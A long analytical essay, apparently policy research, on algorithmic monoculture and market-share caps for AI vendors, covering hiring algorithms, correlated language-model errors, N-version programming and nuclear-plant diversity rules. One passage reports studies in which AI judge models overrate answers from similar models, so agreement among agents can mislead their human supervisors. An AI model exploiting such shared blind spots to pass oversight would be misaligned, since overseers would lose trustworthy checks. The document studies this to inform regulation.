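Hedden and Raghavan argue that relying on one algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend on a single ranking. The study partly supports this, since the researchers could follow people across 156 employers only because one company held all the records. It also shows that a central record helps little if the audit averages over all the data.

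### The case for outlawing dominance

Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had already argued that rejection at this scale is a distinct moral wrong. They start with a single employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces. They think this usually doesn't wrong the applicant, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Employers do have a duty not to reject people for reasons such as race.

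The judgment changes when one tool makes the same mistake across a large part of the labour market. The applicant loses many opportunities, and Creel and Hellman argue that a loss of this size needs a justification. There is none if the tool is bad at picking employees. There may be none even if the tool is accurate, since helping employers meet their goals may not outweigh shutting someone out of work. They would worry less about a tool that only one or two employers use, or one that controls access to something less important than a job or a loan.

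They write that the simplest remedy would be for the state to make it illegal for one company or its algorithms to "dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending". They encourage this but don't say what share counts as dominance, which a share cap would set.

They add that the remedy may not be enough, because good data are expensive and competing companies often train on the same few datasets. In medical AI, for example, developers disproportionately used data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

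### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If two firms share a ranking and each hires one person, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. As long as the numbers of jobs and applicants stay the same, so does the number of people without a job.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms in advance, so every ranking is equally likely.

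- If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C misses out in the two that put C last, so C's risk is 2/6, or one third.
- If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out when Firm 1 puts A or B first, as four of its six rankings do, and Firm 2 prefers the other remaining candidate to C, as three of its six do. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, which is again one third.

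The result assumes we know nothing about the algorithms. Suppose one of them always puts C last. If both firms use it, C never gets a job. If only Firm 1 uses it and Firm 2 ranks applicants at random, C misses out half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. One person goes without a job either way, but C no longer carries all the risk, so a cap can benefit applicants in this way even if it creates no jobs.

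Hedden and Raghavan argue similarly about minorities. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, a shared algorithm would certainly exclude a whole group, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but separate ones occasionally could, because a person can be rejected by every employer without coming last in any ranking. The pymetrics disparities were far less extreme than ranking a whole group last, since the models recommended more than half of all Black applications.

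#### Why separate algorithms raise the bar

Peng and Garg reach the same conclusion about numbers in a market with many firms. In their model, each applicant has a true value, but firms see only a score with random error. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose score exceeds its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that fills every job.

Under monoculture each applicant has one score, while under polyculture each has a separate score from every firm and needs only the highest to exceed the cutoff. Firms must therefore set a higher cutoff under polyculture, or they would hire too many people. As an extreme case, suppose 25 firms together have jobs for half of the applicants and scores are purely random. A shared algorithm would approve 50 per cent of applicants, while each of 25 separate algorithms would approve only 2.7 per cent.

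The two systems still treat individuals differently. Under monoculture, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can choose their favourite. Under polyculture, people more often settle for a firm they like less, though strong candidates are less likely to end up with nothing. Extra applications also help more under polyculture, because each one is scored separately. That favours people with the time and money to apply widely. Peng and Garg don't address whether a shared algorithm could spread racial or class bias.

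The cutoff at pymetrics, by contrast, stayed at 0.5 however many jobs there were. If employers hired everyone above a fixed score, polyculture would leave fewer people without work, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this is because employers would be creating more jobs. In practice, pymetrics recommended roughly 1,400 people for the average position, and the employer still had to choose among them. The study therefore shows who may never reach a recruiter, but it doesn't show that more people ended up unemployed.

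Creel has argued in later work that an applicant has a real chance only if a human considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that getting past the software can bring confidence or interview practice, but they think these benefits are usually worth little if the applicant doesn't get a job.

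#### Being rejected year after year

A fixed number of jobs is less reassuring if the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes this more likely, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that polyculture can exclude the same person repeatedly. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms then reverse their rankings, B misses out again.

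They say a monoculture that scores people once and for all is a caricature. The 330-day rule at pymetrics came fairly close to it for most of a year. An applicant could gain a new qualification in that time, but the next employer's model would still use the same game results. A regulator could address this without a cap by requiring vendors to let people retake the test sooner.

#### When jobs stay empty

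Firms can also fill fewer jobs if they all pursue the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of applicants. If ten firms each interview one person and all choose the top scorer, they make at most one hire between them. If they instead interview ten different people who each have a 90 per cent chance of passing, they make nine hires on average.

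Firms that anticipate the competition can avoid most of this waste by interviewing applicants whom other firms will overlook. In the model, when there are many such firms and each can hold few interviews, they do almost as well as a central planner could. But to anticipate the competition, a firm has to know how many others are pursuing each applicant. Baek and colleagues found that a firm could need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own records. A shared hiring platform could give firms this information directly.

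A cap would ease the crowding if it led firms to use different rankings. It would also spread the information about competition across several platforms, so none could give employers all of it.

### Combining several models in one system

Hedden and Raghavan offer an ensemble as an alternative to separate models. It could average the models' scores or give each applicant the highest one. In Peng and Garg's market, an ensemble of many algorithms that used the highest score would do as well as the separate firms. Averaging works even better when the errors follow a normal distribution, because the average uses all the information, while the highest score may be a fluke.

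They doubt this is practical because of the extra work involved. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another studies their social media, a combined system would need both, even though the second may add little to the first. If the independent judgments come from human managers, every manager would have to assess every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Combining the 555 pymetrics models would be much easier but probably not very useful, since they rely on largely the same games.

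An average also gives every employer the same answer, so an applicant it wrongly screens out is screened out by all of them. Creel and Hellman prefer a system that keeps several models of similar accuracy and picks one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all except Juan. An employer has no reason to prefer either model, but if every employer uses the first, Alice never gets an interview. Choosing between the models at random gives both Alice and Juan a chance, with little or no loss of accuracy.

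One vendor could supply an entire market with four models under a cap on models, but not under a cap on providers. The model cap might then be the better rule for reducing errors about individual applicants, provided the four models give different results for the same applicant.

### Outages and domains without a fixed number of places

A fixed number of jobs protects applicants as a group because one person's rejection leaves a place for someone else. That protection doesn't apply in an outage, because delaying one applicant's hiring doesn't open a place for another. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if HireVue stopped working for a long period, thousands of employers, including federal agencies, might have to delay hiring.

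The same is true of many mistakes outside hiring. If software misses a tumour on one patient's scan, no other patient gets a better diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan think their argument roughly fits lending and college admissions, where the supply of loans or places is limited. They accept that it fails for film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. The fit is loose even in lending, because a fault that made every bank too cautious could reduce total lending.

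The argument from market forces is also weaker for outages. A firm that pays for a backup supplier avoids its own losses, but it has no reason to consider the extra disruption to everyone else when many firms fail at once.

The same doubt about independence applies fully to outages, since two vendors that rent servers from the same cloud company can fail together. A system that combines several models can keep working through an outage if the models run on separate companies' servers and it can produce a score without one of them. If it needs an answer from every model, it will fail more often than any one of them would alone.

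## Language models: do different companies' systems make different mistakes?

A provider cap protects people from one model's mistakes only if competing companies' models get different cases wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show whether they do. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants. Every good applicant can still get a loan somewhere if the mistakes fall on different people, but a fifth of them can't get one from any of the five if the lenders all reject the same people.

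*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked for shared failures of this kind in commercial image, speech and text systems, including some from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Employers increasingly use these models to sort job applications.

### Wrong answers in common

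Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

The study covered more than 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions,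 most with ten options. Agreement there was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance.

The 60 per cent figure leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so it is not the probability that a second supplier's model repeats the first one's mistake. It also does not apply directly to yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, where two wrong answers are always the same.

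In a third test, which was closer to a real decision, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own for a quarter of the résumé-job pairs. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points). On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy made a larger difference. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more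 accurate, and therefore more attractive to buyers, the figure was about 74 per cent.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A cap on each provider's share would count them as coming from separate suppliers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They built on a formula that compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

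similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, the similarity is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for how confident each model was. Mistakes still became more similar as models became more capable.

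### How many applicants every model rejects

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviews its top quarter. If every firm uses the same model, the same quarter of applicants gets all the interviews and 75 per cent get none. If 20 firms choose independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) get none. When 20 firms used different language models, around 20 per cent got none.

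Using several models removed most of the exclusion but still left far more exclusion than independent choices would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job. Firms that used several models from one company excluded only slightly more people than firms that chose models from any company. In this simulation, most of the benefit came from using different models, and a cap on each model would achieve that without limiting any provider.

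When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one job to fill, the results matched Peng and Garg's theory. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job if all firms used the same model, and raised it sevenfold if firms ranked people at random. Firms did worst when they shared one randomly chosen model, and hired the best people when each used a recent model from a leading company. Those recent models were more correlated with each other than randomly chosen models were, but their accuracy more than made up for it.

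In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested for both monoculture and the opposite concern, "multiplicity", in which many equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person, so the person's outcome depends on which model a decision-maker happens to choose. They ran 50 models, from small open ones to leading commercial products, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. According to the project's code page, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, the models received no worked examples, and the comparison kept only those within five percentage points of the best model's accuracy. That selection resembles the choice a buyer would face under a cap, since few would accept a much worse model.

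Neither fear was fully confirmed. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also varied a single model's predictions somewhat, so employers who write their own prompts may get a little diversity without switching suppliers.

Both papers find that different language models' mistakes overlap more than those of fully independent models, but less than if everyone used one shared model. They differ on how many people get an unfavourable decision from every model, and the tasks may explain much of that difference. The firms in Kim and colleagues' study rejected three quarters of applicants, good or bad, which makes rejection by every firm far more likely than in a task where most people get a favourable decision.

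### Hard cases or shared flaws

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They then checked whether the models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and the models fell into clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and what they were built from.

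The method can miss a flaw that every model shares, because it infers a question's difficulty from the models' failures and so treats the questions that expose the flaw as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. Correlation appeared when they added other companies' models, which got right some of the questions that OpenAI's models had missed. They could not tell whether the models on Helm were independent or so alike that the data could not reveal their correlation. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement between models.

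Every model may wrongly reject the same applicant because the models share a flaw or because the case is truly hard. The cause hardly matters to the applicant, since the models fail together either way, much as separately written programs did on some inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But it does affect the remedy, because a model trained differently could correct a shared flaw, while a hard case may need a person to look at it.

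### What several suppliers are worth

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If the errors of *n* equally good models have an average correlation of *a*, averaging their answers reduces random error by as much as averaging this many independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*)

The result never exceeds 1/*a*, however many models there are. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred suppliers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

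*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they judge which of two answers is better. On one standard test, leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, while Google's Gemini models had 0.40 with one another, so changing provider brought no extra independence. By the formula, two suppliers with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.9. Tightening a cap from 50 to 20 per cent, which raises the minimum number of suppliers from two to five, would therefore add the equivalent of about half an independent supplier.

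Pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model (a model whose parameters anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so a regulator could get more independence there only by accepting more mistakes. On a second test, about safety, the leading models lost most of their accuracy advantage.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for repeated estimates from one model and 0.59 for estimates from different models. Thirty estimates are therefore worth 1.1 independent ones when they come from one model and 1.65 when they come from different models. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so the case for capping model families depends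 on the task.

#### Forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, estimated the probability of 568 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the result almost unchanged.

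Spiro's method raises that figure because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and answer close to 50 per cent every time. Both will be about 50 percentage points too low whenever the event happens and about 50 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated without any common bias. The 0.77 shows that the three models were often wrong together, but not that they had the same flaw. The résumé correlation has a similar weakness, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

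All of these correlations are below about 0.95, the level at which a second model stopped helping in Belgaid's formula, though they measure different kinds of error.

#### When every model is wrong

Pairwise correlations between models' errors may not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, so each pair has a correlation of zero. If either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, all three never fail together. If either one or all three are wrong on each question, with each combination equally likely, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. A regulator who limited only pairwise correlation could not distinguish these two cases.

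Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured joint failure in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. A few faulty answer keys would also inflate the measured rate, because a wrong key makes every model look wrong.

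Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models all fail together, since at least one of 67 models can easily guess the right option. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, all the models failed on 12.7 per cent. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors on a mixed set of questions correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

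### Advice, ideas and other open-ended answers

Many questions people ask language models have no single right answer. A soldier asking for possible plans or a manager asking for ideas may still get much the same suggestions from every company's model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

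Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether this sameness was growing. They studied 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests and took a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between answers. They compared each model only with models that other providers released around the same time.

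On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the ordinary requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models did not account for the decline, Patel and colleagues redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per company in each period. The distance fell between periods in every sample.

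*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in various categories and found that their answers were extremely similar. Of the condiments named other than "ketchup", 91 per cent were "mustard". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. After allowing for how advanced each model was, newer models as a whole did not conform more than older ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models conformed more with each release, while the fifth generation of Claude conformed less.

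Similar ideas are not necessarily mistakes, so these studies don't measure how often a second supplier's system would correct the first's errors. Their findings matter most when a decision-maker wants a range of options or an opponent could benefit from predicting the advice.

### Why separately built models resemble one another

#### The same web pages

Most leading models learn from large public collections of text such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. If the pages contain a common error, every company's model can pick it up. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to err on the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learned their biases from human writing. If so, handing part of a domain back to human staff would not remove those biases either.

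Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when models trained on the same data must fail together. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual but qualified group, and the training data are a random sample of 1,000 people. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing the group entirely. If it does, every model trained on it lacks evidence that such people are qualified, and all of them may reject a member of the group, however many companies trained them. If five companies each collected their own sample of 1,000, the chance that all five missed the group would be 0.7 per cent. A shared sample would need 5,000 people to make the risk as low.

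Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a shared failure to *γ* requires a sample that grows at least in proportion to log(1/*γ*). Each tenfold cut in the risk therefore needs roughly the same amount of extra data.

Other mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same model from a fresh sample if the random choices stay fixed. Such a model's mistakes depend mainly on the random choices rather than the sample, and the chance that every version fails on a given case falls exponentially with the number of versions. One company could supply all the versions. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has shown that the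 methods used to train large language models are replicable.

#### Similar training methods

After learning from web text, a language model usually goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people like. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten providers before and after this stage. Each model chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age.

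Post-training made the models' choices much more alike. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Part of this change was an improvement, because the models became better at matching applicants' skills and experience to the job. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants, and on average the models were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose them. Exclusion rates after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

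Bone and colleagues traced both changes in one model, Olmo, whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. The bias against older applicants and the largest gain in judging qualifications came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *The One-Word Census* also found that this stage moved models furthest toward the common answer. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes a related narrowing within single models. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers.

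#### Training on other models' outputs

A developer can also train a model on a competitor's answers, a practice called distillation. The new model may then copy the competitor's mistakes along with its skills. Patel and colleagues could not rule out such hidden links between the companies they compared, and none of these studies measured how much of the similarity comes from distillation. It is one possible explanation for the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models.

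A provider cap leaves all three causes in place, because every company can keep using the same web pages and methods. It might even encourage distillation, because it guarantees work for weaker suppliers, and copying the leader's answers is a cheap way for them to catch up.

### Using one company's model to check another's

Similarity between models also weakens a claimed benefit of polyculture, that disagreements between systems reveal mistakes. Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that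 resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy.

Kim and colleagues saw the same effect across companies. A model acting as a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, warns that when several AI agents agree because they share a weakness, the people supervising them can mistake the agreement for proof of reliability. For an auditor too, agreement between two companies' models is weak evidence that both are right.

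### Mistakes can coincide when outages do not

These correlations describe models' answers, but outages depend on servers, networks and software updates. Two models that make the same mistakes can run in separate data centres and almost never go down at the same time. A high error correlation is therefore not a reason to reject a provider cap meant to limit outages. Similar answers also make a competitor a better backup, because customers who switch during an outage will notice less change.

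A withdrawal can also affect only one company's models. The US order of June 2026 applied to two of Anthropic's models, and a customer could have switched to another company's model, even one that gave very similar answers. But an order targeting an ability that all the leading models share could remove several at once.

A new fault in one company's model may also leave other companies' models unaffected. If a bad update makes a lending model reject everyone with a foreign address, competitors' models will work as before unless they received the same change. The benchmark studies can't measure this protection, because they test the weaknesses models have in normal use. Some attacks work on models from several companies, so a second supplier gives less protection against them than against a faulty update.

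## Independently written software: an experiment, nuclear plants and Ethereum

Engineers used separately built systems to guard against shared faults long before anyone compared the mistakes of language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. A computer runs all the versions in parallel and acts on the majority answer. The method assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. If so, and each version fails on one input in a thousand, a given pair of versions fails together on only one input in a million.

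By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs for its flaps and slats, with a system that disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways ran a pair of programs near Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the two disagreed. Neither safeguard works if both programs make the same mistake, because their outputs still match.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

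Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

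Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The gap is wider still for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 cases, when independent failures would have produced less than one. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

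Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or copying is unlikely to explain them.

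Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also thought ordinary testing might catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions.

Uneven difficulty is enough to produce joint failures even if the programmers never communicate. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, any given program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000 overall, or a hundred times as often as independence predicts. In general, if *θ* is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, then

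P(two programs both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance disappears only if every input is equally hard. Hiring more teams of the same kind doesn't reduce it. It helps to add a team whose methods make different inputs hard, but the errors of different companies' AI systems overlap, which suggests that switching companies often doesn't achieve this.

### The dispute over the experiment

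Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They called its programming process casual and its problem too small, and argued that stricter working rules would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, 82 faults were removed from the programs of six two-person teams before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

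Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Many joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but happened to affect the same inputs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

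The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor stand-in for industrial software, but their prediction that better methods would restore independence failed. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that the failures were not independent. That study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, treats the degree of independence as what determines the value of redundancy.

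The degree of independence between programs becomes impossible to measure when failures have to be extremely rare. American aviation rules allowed critical systems about one failure per billion hours, which would take a single machine 114,000 years to run. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can establish independence by experiment at failure rates that low. An AI regulator would face the same problem, because it could test how often two models make the same everyday mistakes but not how likely they are to share a catastrophic one.

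### What the separate versions were still worth

Diversity reduced failures, but by far less than the theory predicted. In their reply, Knight and Leveson reported that a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and three versions voting together failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, that figure would have been about one. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures thirtyfold.

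Under a share cap, each decision goes to one system, so there is no vote, but the million test cases still suggest what a cap would have done. No more than eight versions failed on any one case. If each version had guarded an equal number of cities, the worst input would have left 30 per cent of them undefended. A single version guarding every city would have left them all undefended whenever it failed, though the average number of undefended cities would have been the same if that version had been chosen at random.

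Any of the six versions that never failed would have been a better choice, but all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have identified those six before running the million cases. When ordinary testing can't distinguish the best system from the rest, it is easy to overestimate how much a cap reduces accuracy.

High costs mostly limited N-version programming to safety-critical work. Language models have now made programs cheap to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes a revival of experiments with many versions. However, versions written by one model may well share its tendencies.

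### Nuclear plants and the second way to shut down

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Plants install several identical channels so that the system still works if a part in one of them breaks. Identical channels don't protect against a software mistake, because they all run the same code.

In 1969, American regulators asked reactor manufacturers to look for this kind of failure in their designs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now sets out the main rules in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review digital systems. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" so that the protection function is not lost. Criterion 26 requires two independent systems of "different design principles" to control the nuclear reaction.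 One must use control rods, and in many reactors the other adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

Neither criterion limits the share of the work that one system may do. Criterion 26 requires more of the rods, which must handle sudden upsets, than of the second system, which must handle only slower, planned changes. A hospital could copy this arrangement by having the best diagnostic model read every scan while a simpler, separately built program checked for dangerous mistakes. The hospital would keep the leading model's full accuracy, but a share cap would forbid this setup.

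The comparison is limited because a reactor has a safe state. If there is any doubt, the backup can shut the reactor down, though some electricity is lost. A lender that rejects every applicant, or an army that stops giving its soldiers advice, is not in a safe state.

#### What counts as different

The NRC's method for assessing diversity, published in 1994, considers differences in design, equipment, function and people, among other things. For example, two systems might use different algorithms or different makes of hardware, one might respond to pressure and the other to temperature, or separate teams might have written their software.

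Knight and Leveson's results suggest that using separate developers provides only weak diversity on its own, since their students worked apart and still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Separate developers are also the only kind of diversity that a cap on each AI provider's share guarantees. A difference in function addresses the cause more directly, because an input that is hard to judge from pressure may be easy to judge from temperature. Similarly, two credit models would be more usefully different if one judged applicants by their bank transactions and the other by their record of repaying loans.

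There is no accepted way to measure how much diversity a system has. A method from 2010 calculates a figure, but the NRC warns reviewers that the method "has not been benchmarked" and shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision.

#### How the policy loosened

The NRC set its policy on common-cause failures in digital systems in 1993, and plant owners came to see it as an obstacle to replacing ageing analogue equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, described such failures as an issue that "must be overcome" to modernise existing plants (NEI, 2023). NRC staff had already asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, which in some cases could mean having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*).

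The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. An applicant must still identify possible common-cause failures and analyse each one. It can then show that the plant would prevent or withstand the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. Testing and other measures can replace diversity if the applicant shows they are adequate. If a failure matters and the applicant can't show this, the plant must have a diverse means of dealing with it.

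That diverse means can be an existing system, or an operator working by hand if there is enough time. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable to cover the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes something comparably safe.

The amount of scrutiny depends on what is at stake. A system that shuts down the reactor gets a detailed assessment, while one that cools the control room gets a less detailed one, because staff have other ways to manage the temperature. An AI regulator could sort decision domains by what is at stake before capping any one system's share of them.

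NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would add to regulation an explicit duty to address common-cause failures in safety systems, while leaving the methods to guidance. A much broader overhaul, proposed in 2026, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria by giving reasons in their application, without seeking a formal exemption. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the overhaul, but its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) warns that the drive to remove prescriptive rules could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities.

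Common-cause failures have occurred at nuclear plants. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* describes a Brookhaven National Laboratory study that found 97 digital failures in reports from American plants between January 2005 and May 2016. Eighteen were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. In one, at the Oconee plant in 2011, an incorrect torque value stopped containment isolation valves from closing. Separately written software would not have helped if engineers had entered the same wrong value in every version.

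### Ethereum: a safe share that follows from the voting rule

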